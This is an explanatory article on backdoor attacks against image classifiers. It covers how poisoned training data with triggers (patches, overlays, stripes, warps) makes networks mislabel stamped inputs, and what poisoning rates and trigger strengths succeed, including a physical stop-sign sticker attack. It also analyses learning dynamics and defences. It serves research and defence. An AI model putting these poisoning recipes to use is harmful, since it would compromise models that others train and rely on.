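# How neural networks learn backdoor triggers alongside their main task

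## Background: poisoned data, triggers and overparameterised networks

A backdoor attack tampers with a neural network's training so that the network works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer chosen by the attacker whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually do this through data poisoning: they slip a small number of doctored examples into the training data, and the victim then trains on the whole dataset as usual. Anyone who trains on data from the open web or an outside supplier runs this risk.

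Most of the literature treats backdoors as a security problem, but they also allow unusually clean experiments on how networks learn. Unlike with ordinary data, whoever plants the trigger knows exactly which extra rule the data contain, how many examples support it and how visible the pattern is.

### Training a classifier

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for testing image classifiers, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Researchers normally train on 50,000 and keep the other 10,000 for testing.

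The network receives each photograph as a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colour values per pixel) and processes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds some constants, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. The last layer produces ten probabilities, one per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, written θ, and training searches for good values of θ.

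"Good" here means a low loss. For classifiers the loss is usually cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that image's label. An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, for a loss of about 2.3. The loss is about 0.1 when the label's probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training loss is the average over all the training images. It is calculated from whatever labels the data file contains, so training fits the network to false labels in the same way as true ones.

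The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Working out the slopes over all 50,000 images for every step would be slow, so in practice each step uses a small random batch, and the method goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent. One full pass through the training set is an epoch. With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 is about 390 steps, and a training run might last 100 epochs.

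### A backdoor in CIFAR-10

Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, pastes a small black-and-white grid into the corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". The grid is the trigger, "airplane" is the target class, and the 5,000 altered images are the poisoned examples, so the poisoning rate ρ is 10%.

If the attacker picked the images at random from all ten classes, the training set now has about 9,500 images labelled "airplane", and more than half of them carry the grid.

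The experimenter evaluates the trained network with two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of the 10,000 untouched test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of the 9,000 non-airplane test images that the network labels "airplane" after the grid is stamped on them. Real airplanes are excluded because "airplane" is already their correct label.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, ran this attack on WideResNet-16-1, a small convolutional network (a design whose layers scan an image for local patterns). The attack success rate was 100%. Clean accuracy was 85.43%, a little under four percentage points below the 89.12% for the same kind of network trained on unpoisoned data. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the drop was only half a point. Poisoning fewer images hardly weakened the attack, which still succeeded 99.52% of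 the time with 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) poisoned.

Both numbers can be high at once because they are measured on different images. Only the stamped test images have a grid in the corner, so a network's behaviour on one set does not limit its behaviour on the other. The poisoned labels are wrong if the grid is ignored, but all 50,000 training labels are consistent with a single rule: "if there is a grid, airplane; otherwise, go by the object."

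*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the first backdoor attack on deep networks by data poisoning, according to *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). *BadNets* starts from a thought experiment in which an attacker who can redesign the system uses two networks, one to do the real task and one to detect the trigger, plus a final stage that overrides the answer when the trigger appears. But the victim usually sets the network's design, so the attacker needs a single standard network to do both jobs.

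On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In one of the trained networks, they found first-layer filters that seemed to detect only the trigger. Their traffic-sign networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and a network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They pointed out that a buyer who checks a network only on clean data will not find the backdoor, because clean data never activates it.

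### Kinds of trigger

Researchers have since tried many patterns besides the corner patch. Six families come up repeatedly:

- A patch replaces a few pixels in a fixed place, as the grid does.
- A blended trigger is a faint second picture over the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, computed each poisoned image as a·k + (1 − a)·x, where x is the original, k is the overlay (a Hello Kitty cartoon in one version) and a is the overlay's weight.
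- A sinusoidal trigger lays faint stripes across the image. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a·sin(2πjf/m) to every pixel in column j of a traffic-sign image m columns wide, with a = 20 and f = 6.
- An input-specific trigger differs from image to image. In the version by Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, a generator produces the patterns, and training discourages a pattern made for one image from working on another.
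- A warping trigger adds no new content and only bends the image slightly, as Nguyen and Tran (2021) did in *WaNet*.
- A feature-space trigger changes something like the style of the picture. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020) describes a version in which a style-transfer network does the restyling.

The letter a in the two formulas is the trigger strength, the size of the change the trigger makes to an input. An attacker can plant a weak trigger to avoid notice and use a stronger one later. Barni and colleagues attacked MNIST with a faint brightness ramp in place of the stripes, stamping it on 30% of the training images of the digit 7. A test trigger of the same strength worked 49% of the time, and one between two and three times as strong worked 87% of the time.

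A network trained on poisoned data may learn a different pattern from the one the attacker planted. With ordinary poisoning, the warping attack gave high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, but Nguyen and Tran found that their networks had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself. They had to add randomly warped images with correct labels to the training set before the networks responded to the intended warp. After that change, the CIFAR-10 network reached 94.15% clean accuracy and a 99.55% attack success rate. An attack success rate near 100% therefore shows that the network has some rule that separates stamped images from clean ones, but not which rule it is.

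Attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. In the CIFAR-10 example, most of the poisoned labels are false, because adding a grid to the corner of an image doesn't change the object it shows. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls these dirty-label attacks. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so that a person inspecting the data sees nothing wrong. Most of the twenty attacks that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) implement in *BackdoorBench* change the labels.

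Barni and colleagues explain why an attack is harder when the labels are left unchanged. If a frog stamped with a grid is labelled "airplane", the network has to use the grid, because nothing else distinguishes the image from the frogs labelled "frog". If the stamped image is an airplane with its correct label, the network can recognise the airplane and ignore the grid. On MNIST, their attack weakened rapidly once fewer than a fifth of the target digit's images carried the trigger. Stamping too many images is also a problem, because the attacker wants the trigger to be sufficient for the target class but not necessary, and the network may instead rely on it and fail to learn what the class looks like.

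Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, got around the difficulty by altering the images so that the object is hard to classify, which makes the trigger the easier cue. Attacks that keep the original labels still succeed less often than attacks that change them when little of the data is poisoned. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Li and colleagues measured success rates between 97% and 100% for four attacks that change labels, compared with 62% for the sinusoidal attack and 54% for Turner's method, which both keep them.

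### Networks that can fit anything

A network is overparameterised when it has enough free parameters to fit every label in its training set, including false ones. Modern image classifiers usually are, and *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) is the standard demonstration.

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) describes an experiment in which every training label in CIFAR-10 was replaced with a random one, so that the labels had nothing to do with the images. A version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for every training image, still fitted all 50,000 labels perfectly. It used the same training settings as with the true labels and took only modestly longer to train. On the test images it scored 9.78%, about what random guessing would score. When trained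 on the true labels, without the usual measures against overfitting, the same network also reached 100% on the training set but scored 85.75% on the test set.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples that consist of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 weights, a small network by current standards. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent found such weights in the experiments.

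Parameter counts are only a rough guide to what a network can fit, so it is safer to assess that directly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable parameter but can fit training sets of any size.

The random-label result was hard to reconcile with the statistical theory of the time. That theory predicts good results on new data when the set of functions a learner can choose from is limited, or when the learner gives up some fit to the training data for a simpler function. Large networks meet neither condition but still do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a later finding, "double descent", that added to the problem. As a model grows, its test error falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training set perfectly, then falls again.

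In another of Zhang's experiments, only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random. The networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random ones instead of jumping straight to chance. The networks learned the true signal that remained and memorised the rest. This bears directly on backdoors because a poisoned dataset is also partly corrupted, although its false labels follow a pattern.

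### False labels that carry over to new images

Given the random-label experiments, it is unsurprising that a network can fit 5,000 poisoned labels. The 100% attack success rate is surprising because it is measured on test images that were not in the training set. An overparameterised network could reach a training loss of practically zero by storing each poisoned image separately (roughly, memorisation), which is more or less what random labels force it to do. The attack would then fail, because adding the grid to a new photograph of a frog would not change the network's prediction. Yet training on poisoned data reliably produces a general rule about the grid, usually before the network has learned to classify the ten classes well.

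Chen and colleagues backdoored a face-recognition network with 57 poisoned photographs in a training set of about 600,000, so that it identified anyone wearing a certain pair of purple sunglasses as the target person more than 90% of the time. They also offered an early explanation of why a simpler attack works, in which the trigger was one particular photograph with random noise added. They reasoned that the poisoned examples and the later test inputs come from the same distribution, and that a network able to fit its training data will also do well on new data from the same distribution. This does not hold in general, because a network can fit randomly labelled data perfectly and still score no better than chance on new data from the same distribution. Poisoned examples, unlike randomly labelled ones, all share a regularity, but that does not explain why gradient descent finds it when memorising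 the examples one by one would lower the training loss just as well.

The popular answer is that gradient descent inherently favours simple solutions, and one rule about a grid is surely simpler than 5,000 separate exceptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity, which belongs to a single trained model, with success on new data, so the explanation relies on the word "simplicity" where it needs an argument. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to study backdoors, because an experimenter can make the planted rule fainter, rarer or more complicated and observe the effect.

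The closest naturally occurring equivalent of a trigger is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, and the classifier had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan. The paper distinguishes shortcuts, which keep working on new examples until the source of the data changes, from overfitting features, which fail even on new examples from the same source. By this distinction, whatever a network uses to fit random labels is overfitting, and a trigger is a deliberately planted shortcut.

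## The dual-task view and the learning curves behind it

An experimenter who has planted a trigger can measure how well a network fits the poisoned examples, separately from the rest, throughout training. Li and colleagues did this for nine attacks in 2021. They described training on poisoned data as learning two tasks at once. The clean task is to label the unpoisoned examples correctly, and the backdoor task is to give the target class whenever the trigger is present. They reported that networks learn the backdoor task much faster. Later results are mostly consistent with this, though networks may not learn the backdoor task faster when there are few poisoned examples or when training crops the images at random.

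### Splitting the training loss

Let C(θ) be the average loss over the clean training examples and B(θ) the average loss over the poisoned ones. If a share ρ of the examples is poisoned, the training loss is

L(θ) = (1 − ρ)·C(θ) + ρ·B(θ)

With 5,000 poisoned images among the 50,000 of CIFAR-10, that is 0.9 times the clean average plus 0.1 times the poisoned average. Li and colleagues print the formula as a plain sum of the two averages, as does *DLP* (Ying and Wu, 2023), which presents a defence based on the same idea. But both teams trained their networks in the ordinary way on the pooled data, so the weighted version describes their experiments. A plain sum would be a different training method, in which each poisoned image counts nine times as much as each clean one.

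The formula is an identity that holds for any split of a training set into two groups, such as trucks and everything else. It assumes only that training minimises the plain average loss and that someone can make the split. It does not determine whether the network learns the two groups at different speeds or uses different weights for them. The empirical claim is that B falls much faster than C.

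The weights make that claim less obvious than it might seem. The gradient splits in the same way as the loss:

∇L = (1 − ρ)·∇C + ρ·∇B

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the clean average therefore has nine times the weight of the poisoned average in the full gradient. For a small step with learning rate η, the two averages fall by roughly

drop in C ≈ η·[(1 − ρ)·|∇C|² + ρ·(∇C·∇B)]

drop in B ≈ η·[ρ·|∇B|² + (1 − ρ)·(∇C·∇B)]

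Here |∇C| is the length of the clean gradient, and ∇C·∇B is the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. When they are at right angles, B falls faster than C only if the poisoned gradient is more than √((1 − ρ)/ρ) times as long as the clean one. This threshold is 3 at a poisoning rate of 10% and about 10 at 1%. When the gradients point in partly similar directions, the large clean weight helps reduce B, because steps that help the clean examples also help the poisoned ones.

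B can also fall for reasons unrelated to the trigger. In the CIFAR-10 example, 19% of the training labels are "airplane" and each of the other nine classes has 9%. A network that learned only these frequencies would have an average loss of about 1.66 on the poisoned images and 2.33 on the clean ones. Some gap can therefore open before the network learns anything about grids or objects, although this effect alone could never bring B close to zero. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images really are airplanes, so learning to recognise airplanes also lowers B. Memorising the poisoned images one by one would lower it too, so interpreting the training curve also requires the attack success rate.

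### Nine attacks on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues made nine versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the data poisoned by a different attack. They trained a WideResNet-16-1 on each version for 100 epochs, with an initial learning rate of 0.1, and plotted the average cross-entropy on the clean and the poisoned training images. They left out data augmentation because it weakens backdoors. Augmentation usually makes each training image look a little different from epoch to epoch through random cropping, mirroring and similar changes.

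In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. In six, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate | Poisoned loss almost zero after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Grid | 100% | Yes |
| Trojan | Pattern designed to activate chosen neurons | 100% | Yes |
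| Blend | Overlay of random pixels | 100% | Yes |
| Dynamic | Different pattern for each image | 100% | Yes |
| CL | Grid, plus noise that makes the object hard to classify; labels unchanged | 99.83% | Yes |
| DFST | Change of style | 99.76% | Yes |
| SIG | Faint stripes; labels unchanged | 99.46% | No |
| LBA | Pattern found by optimisation | 99.13% | No |
| FC | Pattern found by optimisation | 88.52% | No |

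The latent backdoor attack (LBA) and feature collision (FC) aim to produce particular activations inside a network rather than a particular visual appearance. Li and colleagues noted that these two attacks slow backdoor learning somewhat, but the loss on poisoned examples still fell faster than the loss on clean examples.

They took the gap as a sign that the backdoor task is much easier. An ordinary dataset mixes easy images with hard ones that take the network many epochs to learn, while every poisoned image contains the same explicit link between a pattern and a label. Why gradient descent learns such a link so early is a separate question with several competing answers.

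A backdoor can work with far fewer than 5,000 poisoned images. When Li and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 0.5%, or 250 images, four of the six attacks they tried still succeeded almost 100% of the time. Trojan and Dynamic could succeed with as few as 50 or 100 images. BadNets already succeeded almost every time at a rate of 1%, but they found that the network learned the backdoor faster at 5% and faster still at 10%, as measured by how quickly the loss on the poisoned images fell.

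Ying and Wu repeated part of the experiment using training accuracy, which is the share of training images to which the network gives the label in the data file. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and SIG, again at 10%. Early in training, accuracy was higher on the poisoned images for both attacks. This is a useful check because average loss can fall when the network becomes more confident about images it already gets right, whereas accuracy rises only when it gets more images right.

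### Changing the rate and the strength

Wu and colleagues ran a broader test on CIFAR-10 with a different network, PreAct-ResNet18, and three attacks: BadNets, the blended overlay and the sinusoidal stripes. They varied the poisoning rate, and for the overlay and the stripes they also varied the trigger strength while holding the rate at 10%. In most cases, with BadNets the exception, the poisoned loss again fell much faster than the clean loss, and it fell faster as the rate or strength increased.

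For the blended attack they also recorded three other quantities in each epoch, separately for clean and poisoned images.

The first was forgetting, which occurs when the network gives a training image its recorded label in one epoch and a different label in the next. The network forgot poisoned images less often as the rate and the strength increased, but it forgot them less often than clean images only when both were high enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues wrote, without that condition, that a network hardly ever forgets a poisoned image once it has learned it. The later wording is more informative because it implies that, with few poisoned images or a faint overlay, the network retains the backdoor task less reliably than the clean task.

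They also measured how far the training images agree about the direction in which each parameter should move. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio of a parameter is

(mean of g)² / (variance of g)

where g is the slope of the loss for that parameter, calculated for one image at a time. The ratio is high when most images push the parameter the same way. Averaged over all parameters, it was much higher for the poisoned images at every rate and strength tested, especially in the early epochs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the shared target class: the poisoned images all pull towards one label, while the clean images pull towards ten.

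The poisoned images also had much larger gradient norms than the clean ones in every setting, and again the difference was greatest early on. B has a small weight in the split loss, so it can fall faster only if the poisoned gradients are larger. This condition is much harder to meet at lower poisoning rates. At 0.1%, or 50 images, the poisoned gradient would have to be about 32 times as long as the clean one if the two were at right angles. Wu and colleagues found that the poisoned gradients were still large and consistent at this rate, but that there were too few poisoned images to dominate the updates.

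*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds some evidence on how early in training clean and poisoned images begin to affect a network differently. It describes a network with an extra "shortcut" branch beside the original one, and compares the size of the gradients in the two branches from the start of training to epoch 6, for eight attacks. At the start, the ratio between the branches was about 1 for both clean and poisoned images. It stayed there for clean images but rose almost at once for poisoned images, to more than 20 for BadNets and more than 1,000 for the sinusoidal attack. Because the extra branch is there to attract the trigger, these ratios don't show how quickly the difference would appear in an ordinary network. They do rule out the simple explanation that the shortcut branch favoured the poisoned images from the outset.

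### Clusters inside the network

Loss and accuracy depend only on a network's output. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the last hidden layer, whose activations the network uses to compute that output. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs without data augmentation, under six attacks, and estimated how much information these activations keep about the input image.

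Liu and colleagues measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is uninformative in an ordinary network, because the activations usually differ at least slightly for every image and so identify the image completely. They therefore added random noise to the activations during training, which blurs small differences, and trained a second network to estimate the mutual information. As one check, they estimated the mutual information between an image and whether it contains the trigger, and got 0.3208 nats (units based on natural logarithms), close to the theoretical maximum of 0.3251 at a 10% poisoning rate.

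Liu and colleagues also mapped the activations with t-SNE, which places images with similar activations close together. With BadNets, the poisoned images quickly formed their own cluster, which later divided into smaller ones. They think the network first learns the trigger and then also encodes the different objects in the stamped images. The blended attack also produced a tight, separate cluster early on, but by the end of training the activations kept almost no information that distinguished one poisoned image from another.

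Two other attacks developed more slowly. Images poisoned by warping were mixed in with the clean ones at first and separated only later. In the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, the poisoned images began scattered among the clean clusters and gradually joined the cluster of the target class.

This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' curve for the same clean-label attack, where the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. One difference is the amount of poison, since Liu and colleagues stamped 25% of the target class, or 2.5% of the dataset. Also, a network can label images correctly before they form a distinct cluster on a t-SNE map, and these maps distort distances. The cluster results support the view that networks start learning patch and overlay triggers early, but leave this doubtful for subtler triggers.

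The choice of network also matters. When Liu and colleagues switched to VGG16, an older design, the activations for BadNets images were harder to tell apart from those for clean images.

### When the clean examples come first

In Wu and colleagues' experiments with BadNets, the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss, the reverse of what Li and colleagues had found. Yet the finished networks had a high attack success rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch is too small to survive the random changes made to images during training. In the earlier version, they specify that these changes may cut the patch off.

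This effect could be large. A common form of random cropping adds a four-pixel border to each side of a CIFAR-10 image and then cuts out a 32-by-32 window at a random position. If the trigger is a 3-by-3 patch in the corner of the image, about 40% of the possible windows miss it entirely, and only about 31% contain all of it. A poisoned image that loses its patch is just a mislabelled image, which the network can fit only by memorising it. Test images are not cropped, so every stamped test image keeps its patch and the attack works. On this account, much of the high loss comes from images that no longer contain a trigger, and the curve understates how fast the network learns the rule.

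Another of Wu and colleagues' results fits this explanation. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to a patch in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. Random mirroring of the training images would have this effect, since it moves a patch from left to right but never from top to bottom. The effect disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained without augmentation and saw BadNets images stand out early. These studies also used different networks, however, so a clean test would be to train one network on the same poisoned data with and without cropping.

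Li and colleagues themselves cite an older study in which the network learned the clean examples first. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, trained a WideResNet-16 on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images and found that, early in training, it was more accurate on the clean images than on the poisoned ones. The trigger was a small X or L. In each attack, the poisoned images all came from one class and were labeled as another. The networks eventually learned the backdoor, with attack success rates between 96.3% and 98.1%.

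Shen and Sanghavi built a defence on this finding. They repeatedly dropped the 2% of training images with the highest loss early in training and retrained on the rest. This removed most of the poisoned images and cut the attack success rate to between 0.1% and 1.3%. The defence would have been unlikely to work if the network had fitted the poisoned images first. Li and colleagues assume the opposite in their own defence and look for poisoned images among those with the lowest loss.

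Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study covering only simple attacks of the BadNets type. That can't be the whole explanation, because BadNets was among the fastest attacks in their own experiment. The poisoning rate is a more likely cause. Shen and Sanghavi's 250 images are 0.5% of the training set, one twentieth of the rate Li and colleagues used for their curves, and both Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found slower learning at lower rates. If the poisoned and clean gradients are at right angles, the poisoned gradient would have to be about 14 times as long as the clean one for the network to learn the backdoor faster at 0.5%, compared with 3 times at 10%. Measuring accuracy instead of loss is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since Ying and Wu also measured accuracy and found that the network learned the poisoned images faster.

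In other experiments, Shen and Sanghavi gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 images false labels without adding a trigger. The false labels were random in one version and systematic in the other, where all the mislabelled images of a class received the same wrong label. In both versions, the network was more accurate early in training on the clean images than on the mislabelled ones, so a consistent false label is not enough for fast learning. The mislabelled images in the systematic version had no visible feature that distinguished them from correctly labelled images of the same class, and a trigger supplies one.

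The clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues provides a further exception. Wu and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' method on it, picking out the 500 images with the lowest loss. All 500 were poisoned when 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, but none were when the rate was 5%.

Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, and this attack stamps only images of the target class, so the two rates correspond to stamping all the airplanes and half of them. That may explain the sudden change. When half the airplanes are unstamped, the network can learn the class from them, and it is slower to learn the stamped ones, which the attacker has made hard to recognise. When every airplane is stamped, the grid perfectly predicts the label.

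### Are stronger attacks learned faster?

Li and colleagues also claimed that networks learn stronger attacks faster, measuring strength by the attack success rate. Their nine-attack experiment fits this claim. The six attacks whose poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs all succeeded at least 99.76% of the time, and the three slower ones at most 99.46%. But that gap of 0.3 percentage points is only 27 images in a test set of 9,000, and could come from chance differences between training runs. Two of the slower attacks, SIG and LBA, still succeeded more than 99% of the time. With eight of the nine attacks above 99%, the success rates are too close together to rank the attacks by strength.

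Part of the claim is also nearly true by definition, because an attack can't succeed unless the network learns the link between trigger and label. Li and colleagues argue that a trigger has to be easy to learn, because otherwise the attack would lose its effect or need many more poisoned examples. This argument almost makes ease of learning part of what "strong" means. The rest of the claim is about timing, and the evidence could have contradicted it. Li and colleagues measured success on fully trained networks, and a rule that a network learns in epoch 50 can work on every test image by epoch 100. Wu and colleagues' BadNets result, with its slow training curve and high final success rate, is a counterexample if one takes the curve at face value.

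Trigger strength is better defined by what the attacker puts in. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) treats the poisoning rate ρ and the trigger strength a as separate inputs and the success rate as the result. It analyses a single artificial neuron that has to separate two clouds of random points, and calculates the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen success rate at each poisoning rate. If the neuron's response is linear, the required a grows in proportion to ρ^(−1/2) as ρ becomes small, so cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can also develop a quadratic response to the trigger, the required a grows only as ρ^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about three times as strong.

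Their solution describes the neuron after training, so it doesn't explain how fast the network learns. But it shows that two attacks with the same success rate can have very different inputs, and the inputs can be set independently of learning speed.

With strength defined this way, the poisoning rate matters partly because it sets how many stamped images the network sees per epoch. On CIFAR-10, that is 5,000 images at a rate of 10% and 500 at 1%. The loss would therefore fall faster per epoch at the higher rate even if the network needed the same number of stamped images to learn the trigger at both rates. Plotting the loss against the number of stamped images seen, instead of the number of epochs, would show whether the number needed changes with the rate.

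When Wu and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 10% and made the overlay or stripes more visible, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster. Neither the definition of success nor the weights in the training loss guarantees that result. However, it applies only within one type of trigger, because there is no common scale for comparing the strength of a patch with that of a warp or a change of style. The claim that stronger attacks are learned faster therefore has good support for a given overlay at different intensities, but much less for a comparison of nine different attacks.

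### Averages and individual examples

All the loss curves are averages over thousands of images, and Li and colleagues warn that some poisoned images can still have a high loss when the average is low. An average of 0.1 over 5,000 images could mean that every image has a loss of 0.1, or that 4,900 have a loss near zero and 100 have a loss of 5. The difference matters because 100 poisoned images are enough for some attacks to succeed.

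The clean average obscures even more variation between images. It falls slowly partly because it includes the hard images, and the easiest clean images may be learned about as early as the poisoned ones.

By epoch 20, the loss on many clean images is as low as the loss on poisoned ones. Li and colleagues trained networks on data with 10% BadNets images and measured what share of the 1% of training images with the lowest loss at that epoch were poisoned. The share was only 26% on CIFAR-10 and 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, but 89% on German traffic signs. Picking at random would have given 10%. So the order in which a network learns poisoned and clean images can be clear in the first epochs and barely visible later, and how long it stays visible depends on the dataset.

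Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found a similar overlap with the blended attack on CIFAR-10, again at a 10% poisoning rate. After they trained a ResNet-18, most of the images with low loss were poisoned, but some clean images had losses just as low, so no fixed threshold separated the groups exactly. Their loss measure was a constant times 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. The overlap remained even though this measure, unlike cross-entropy, has an upper limit, which keeps a few badly fitted images from dominating an average.

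## Why gradient descent fits the trigger early

Because the poisoned images have a small weight in the training loss, a network can fit them first only if their average gradient is unusually large. It is large mainly because the poisoned images all contain the same pattern and carry the same label, which makes their gradients point in similar directions and add up. Clean images of one class differ in almost everything except the label, so one image's gradient cancels much of another's.

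This is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which has one weight per pixel for each class. For every image the classifier has not yet fitted, gradient descent adds a faint copy of the image to the weights for its recorded label. When 5,000 stamped photographs of different things are added this way, the objects blur into grey, but the grid stays sharp because it is always in the same place. With 5,000 photographs of real airplanes, a bluish background may survive, but wings and tails appear in different places and mostly average out. If 5,000 contributions of equal size all have the same sign, they add up to 5,000 times one contribution, but if their signs are random, the total is typically only about 71 times one contribution, the square root of 5,000.

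The high gradient signal-to-noise ratio that Wu, Chen and colleagues measured for poisoned images reflects this agreement.

### One step of logistic regression

For the simplest classifier, we can calculate exactly how strong a trigger has to be for this to matter. The calculation below is an original illustration, not a result from the literature. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of data in much more depth.

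In a simple example, two equally common classes have labels +1 and −1. Positive inputs scatter around a point μ, and negative inputs around −μ. The attacker takes negative examples that make up a share ρ of the whole training set, adds a·v to each and relabels them positive, where v is a unit vector at right angles to μ and a is the trigger strength. The classifier has a weight vector w and predicts the sign of w·x for an input x. An example's margin is its label times w·x, which is positive when the prediction matches the label. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), falls as the margin grows.

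Training starts from w = 0, where every margin is zero and every example pulls equally hard. One gradient step of size η then sets w to η/2 times the average of label times input. That average is μ for the clean examples, because a negative example lies near −μ and its label flips the sign back. For the poisoned examples it is a·v − μ. Together they give

w = (η/2)·[(1 − ρ)μ + ρ(a·v − μ)] = (η/2)·[(1 − 2ρ)μ + ρa·v]

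The average margins after the step are

clean: w·μ = (η/2)·(1 − 2ρ)|μ|²

poisoned: w·(a·v − μ) = (η/2)·[ρa² − (1 − 2ρ)|μ|²]

The poisoned margin depends on the square of the trigger strength, because a stronger trigger both moves the weights further and produces a larger response from them. The subtracted term comes from the rest of the input, which still looks like the negative class.

Suppose ρ = 0.05 and |μ| = 1. The trigger overrides the class once the poisoned margin is positive, which happens when a exceeds √18, or about 4.24. The poisoned margin exceeds the clean one only when a is above 6. When a = 5, the classifier already gives stamped inputs the target class on average, but its loss is higher on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones. A trigger can therefore work even if the classifier doesn't learn it faster than the clean task.

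| Poisoning rate | Trigger overrides the class above | Poisoned margin exceeds the clean margin above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | a = 2.83 | a = 4.00 |
| 5% | a = 4.24 | a = 6.00 |
| 1% | a = 9.90 | a = 14.0 |
| 0.1% | a = 31.6 | a = 44.7 |

The second threshold is always √2 times the first. At low poisoning rates, both are proportional to ρ^(−1/2), the same scaling that Seddik and Seddik derived for a trained neuron with a linear response.

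Under the simplifying assumption that the clean and poisoned gradients are at right angles, the poisoned gradient would have to be 4.36 times as long as the clean one at a poisoning rate of 5%. Here the required ratio rises to 6.08 because the two gradients point slightly against each other. They do so because the poisoned examples pair features of the negative class with a positive label. These false labels make the backdoor task harder at this stage, so the trigger must add enough to the poisoned gradient to compensate.

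### Many kinds of clean image

The example leaves out half of the mechanism because all its clean examples share μ. Real classes are more varied. Suppose each example contains just one of K features that can mark its class, and these features are equally common, equally strong and orthogonal. Each feature then gets only 1/K of the clean gradient, and both thresholds fall by a factor of √K. With ten features and 5% poisoning, the trigger overrides the class when its strength exceeds 1.34, and the classifier fits the poisoned examples better than the clean ones when it exceeds 1.90. With more than 36 features, a trigger no stronger than a single clean feature is enough for both.

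*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) proves a similar result for a small neural network. Each artificial image consists of patches. One patch contains one of K features, with its sign set by the label, and the others contain random noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with the trigger and flips the label. The network applies the same filters to every patch, passes each response through a function that is cubic for small inputs, and adds up the results.

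The update to each filter has one part along the K clean features, one along the trigger, and one along the noise, which points in a different random direction for every example. The poisoned examples all contribute to the trigger part. Their false labels also reduce the part along the clean features, but only slightly when few examples are poisoned.

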